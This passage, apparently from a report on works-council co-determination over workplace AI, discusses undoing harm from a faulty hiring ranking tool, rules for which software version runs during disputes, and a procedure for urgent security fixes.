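The most serious limit is that switching a system off doesn't undo decisions people have already made with its help. Suppose the retailer's new ranking tool processes 300 applications a week for eight weeks before anyone notices that it treats part-time workers worse. If it makes 40 new errors per 1,000 applications, it has misjudged 96 of the 2,400 applicants. Switching it off helps later applicants but not these 96, and some of the jobs will have gone to other people.

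The retailer can at least reopen some cases if it has recorded which version ranked each applicant. Recruiters could look again at part-time workers the tool rejected and invite the good ones to apply for current vacancies. The retailer has to do this fairly soon, because data protection law requires it to delete applications it no longer needs. An agreement that covers only rollback leaves these people out, so it should also include a duty to review past decisions.

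### Who carries the risk during a dispute?

The parties need a rule on which version runs while they argue about an update. Loiseau points out that a company can stop an AI rollout, unlike a move to new offices, but that a suspension always has a cost. The rule largely determines who bears that cost.

| Rule | What runs during the dispute | Who bears the main risk | Who can gain from delay |
|---|---|---|---|
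| Provisional use | The new version | Employees and applicants, who may suffer from its faults | The employer, which already has what it wants |
| Standstill | The old version, or nothing if the provider has retired it | The employer, which pays for software it cannot fully use, and staff who need the tool | The works council, whose bargaining position improves |
| Provisional use with an end date | The new version, until the agreed date | Employees at first, then the employer | Neither side for long |

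The toleration agreement is a German form of the third rule. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI* suggests that the works council tolerate an AI system for a fixed period, during which a group of experts monitors it or the council can audit it. The parties then negotiate a permanent agreement. CMS writes for employers, but the proposal is fair to both sides if the permission lapses at the end of the period even when the parties have not yet agreed.

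The best rule depends on whether a mistake can be undone. If a new model drafts letters that a claims handler reads before sending, provisional use is reasonable because the handler can correct a bad draft. If it ranks job applicants, the harm may be invisible and permanent, so the old version should keep running until the new one has passed its test. This works only if the employer starts the test early enough to finish before the provider retires the old model. After that, a standstill means that recruiters have to read the applications themselves, so the employer should make sure that enough of them still know how.

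The parties can also shift some of the risk of provisional use back to the employer. They might agree that the employer must review every rejected application by hand if the new version later fails. The retailer would then be more cautious about using an untested version for 2,400 applications, because its staff might have to review most of them.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

Employers have a good argument against any veto over updates, because a veto can block security fixes. If attackers have found a way to read customers' letters through the claims assistant, the insurer has to close the gap at once. With an IT committee that meets ten times a year, as Schaeffler's does, a fix would be delayed by about 18 days on average if it had to wait for the next meeting. The delay could also hurt employees, since attackers might steal their data too.

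The argument justifies a separate rule for urgent changes, but not a general freedom to update first and ask later. Such a rule could work as follows:

1. The employer may install a change immediately if it closes a known security gap or stops damage that is already happening.
2. It may change only what this requires. If the supplier delivers a new function in the same package, administrators leave the function switched off.
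3. It tells the works council by the next working day what it changed, why it could not wait and who decided this.
4. The ordinary review follows within, say, 30 days. If the employer does not submit the change for review by then, it has to remove it or replace it with another fix.

The second condition is the hardest to meet with cloud software, because suppliers often deliver all changes in one package and do not always let customers switch off the new functions. In that case the employer can still install the package, because it should not have to choose between leaving a security gap and breaching the agreement. The new function stays under the old limits, so nobody may use its data to assess employees.

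The rule also needs protection against misuse, because an employer under time pressure may label ordinary changes urgent. Gehrmann and colleagues recommend a fast-track procedure for ordinary cases, which would reduce the temptation to do this. The council can also count the urgent changes. If there were two last year and 20 this year, either attacks have increased sharply or the employer is using the rule to avoid the normal procedure.

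New models do not fit easily into such a rule. A provider may withdraw a model because of a dangerous fault and offer only a successor, as OpenAI's terms allow when safety requires it. The insurer then has good reason to stop using the old model immediately, but it does not necessarily need to adopt the successor immediately. Staff could sort the letters themselves for the few days that a test takes. If that is not possible, the insurer could use the successor provisionally and have staff check every letter marked "not urgent" until the results arrive.

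The employer should be able to switch something off without the works council's approval, as long as it informs the council afterwards. For example, an administrator who sees on a Saturday that the assistant is sending customers each other's medical details must be able to stop it without first reaching the council's chair.
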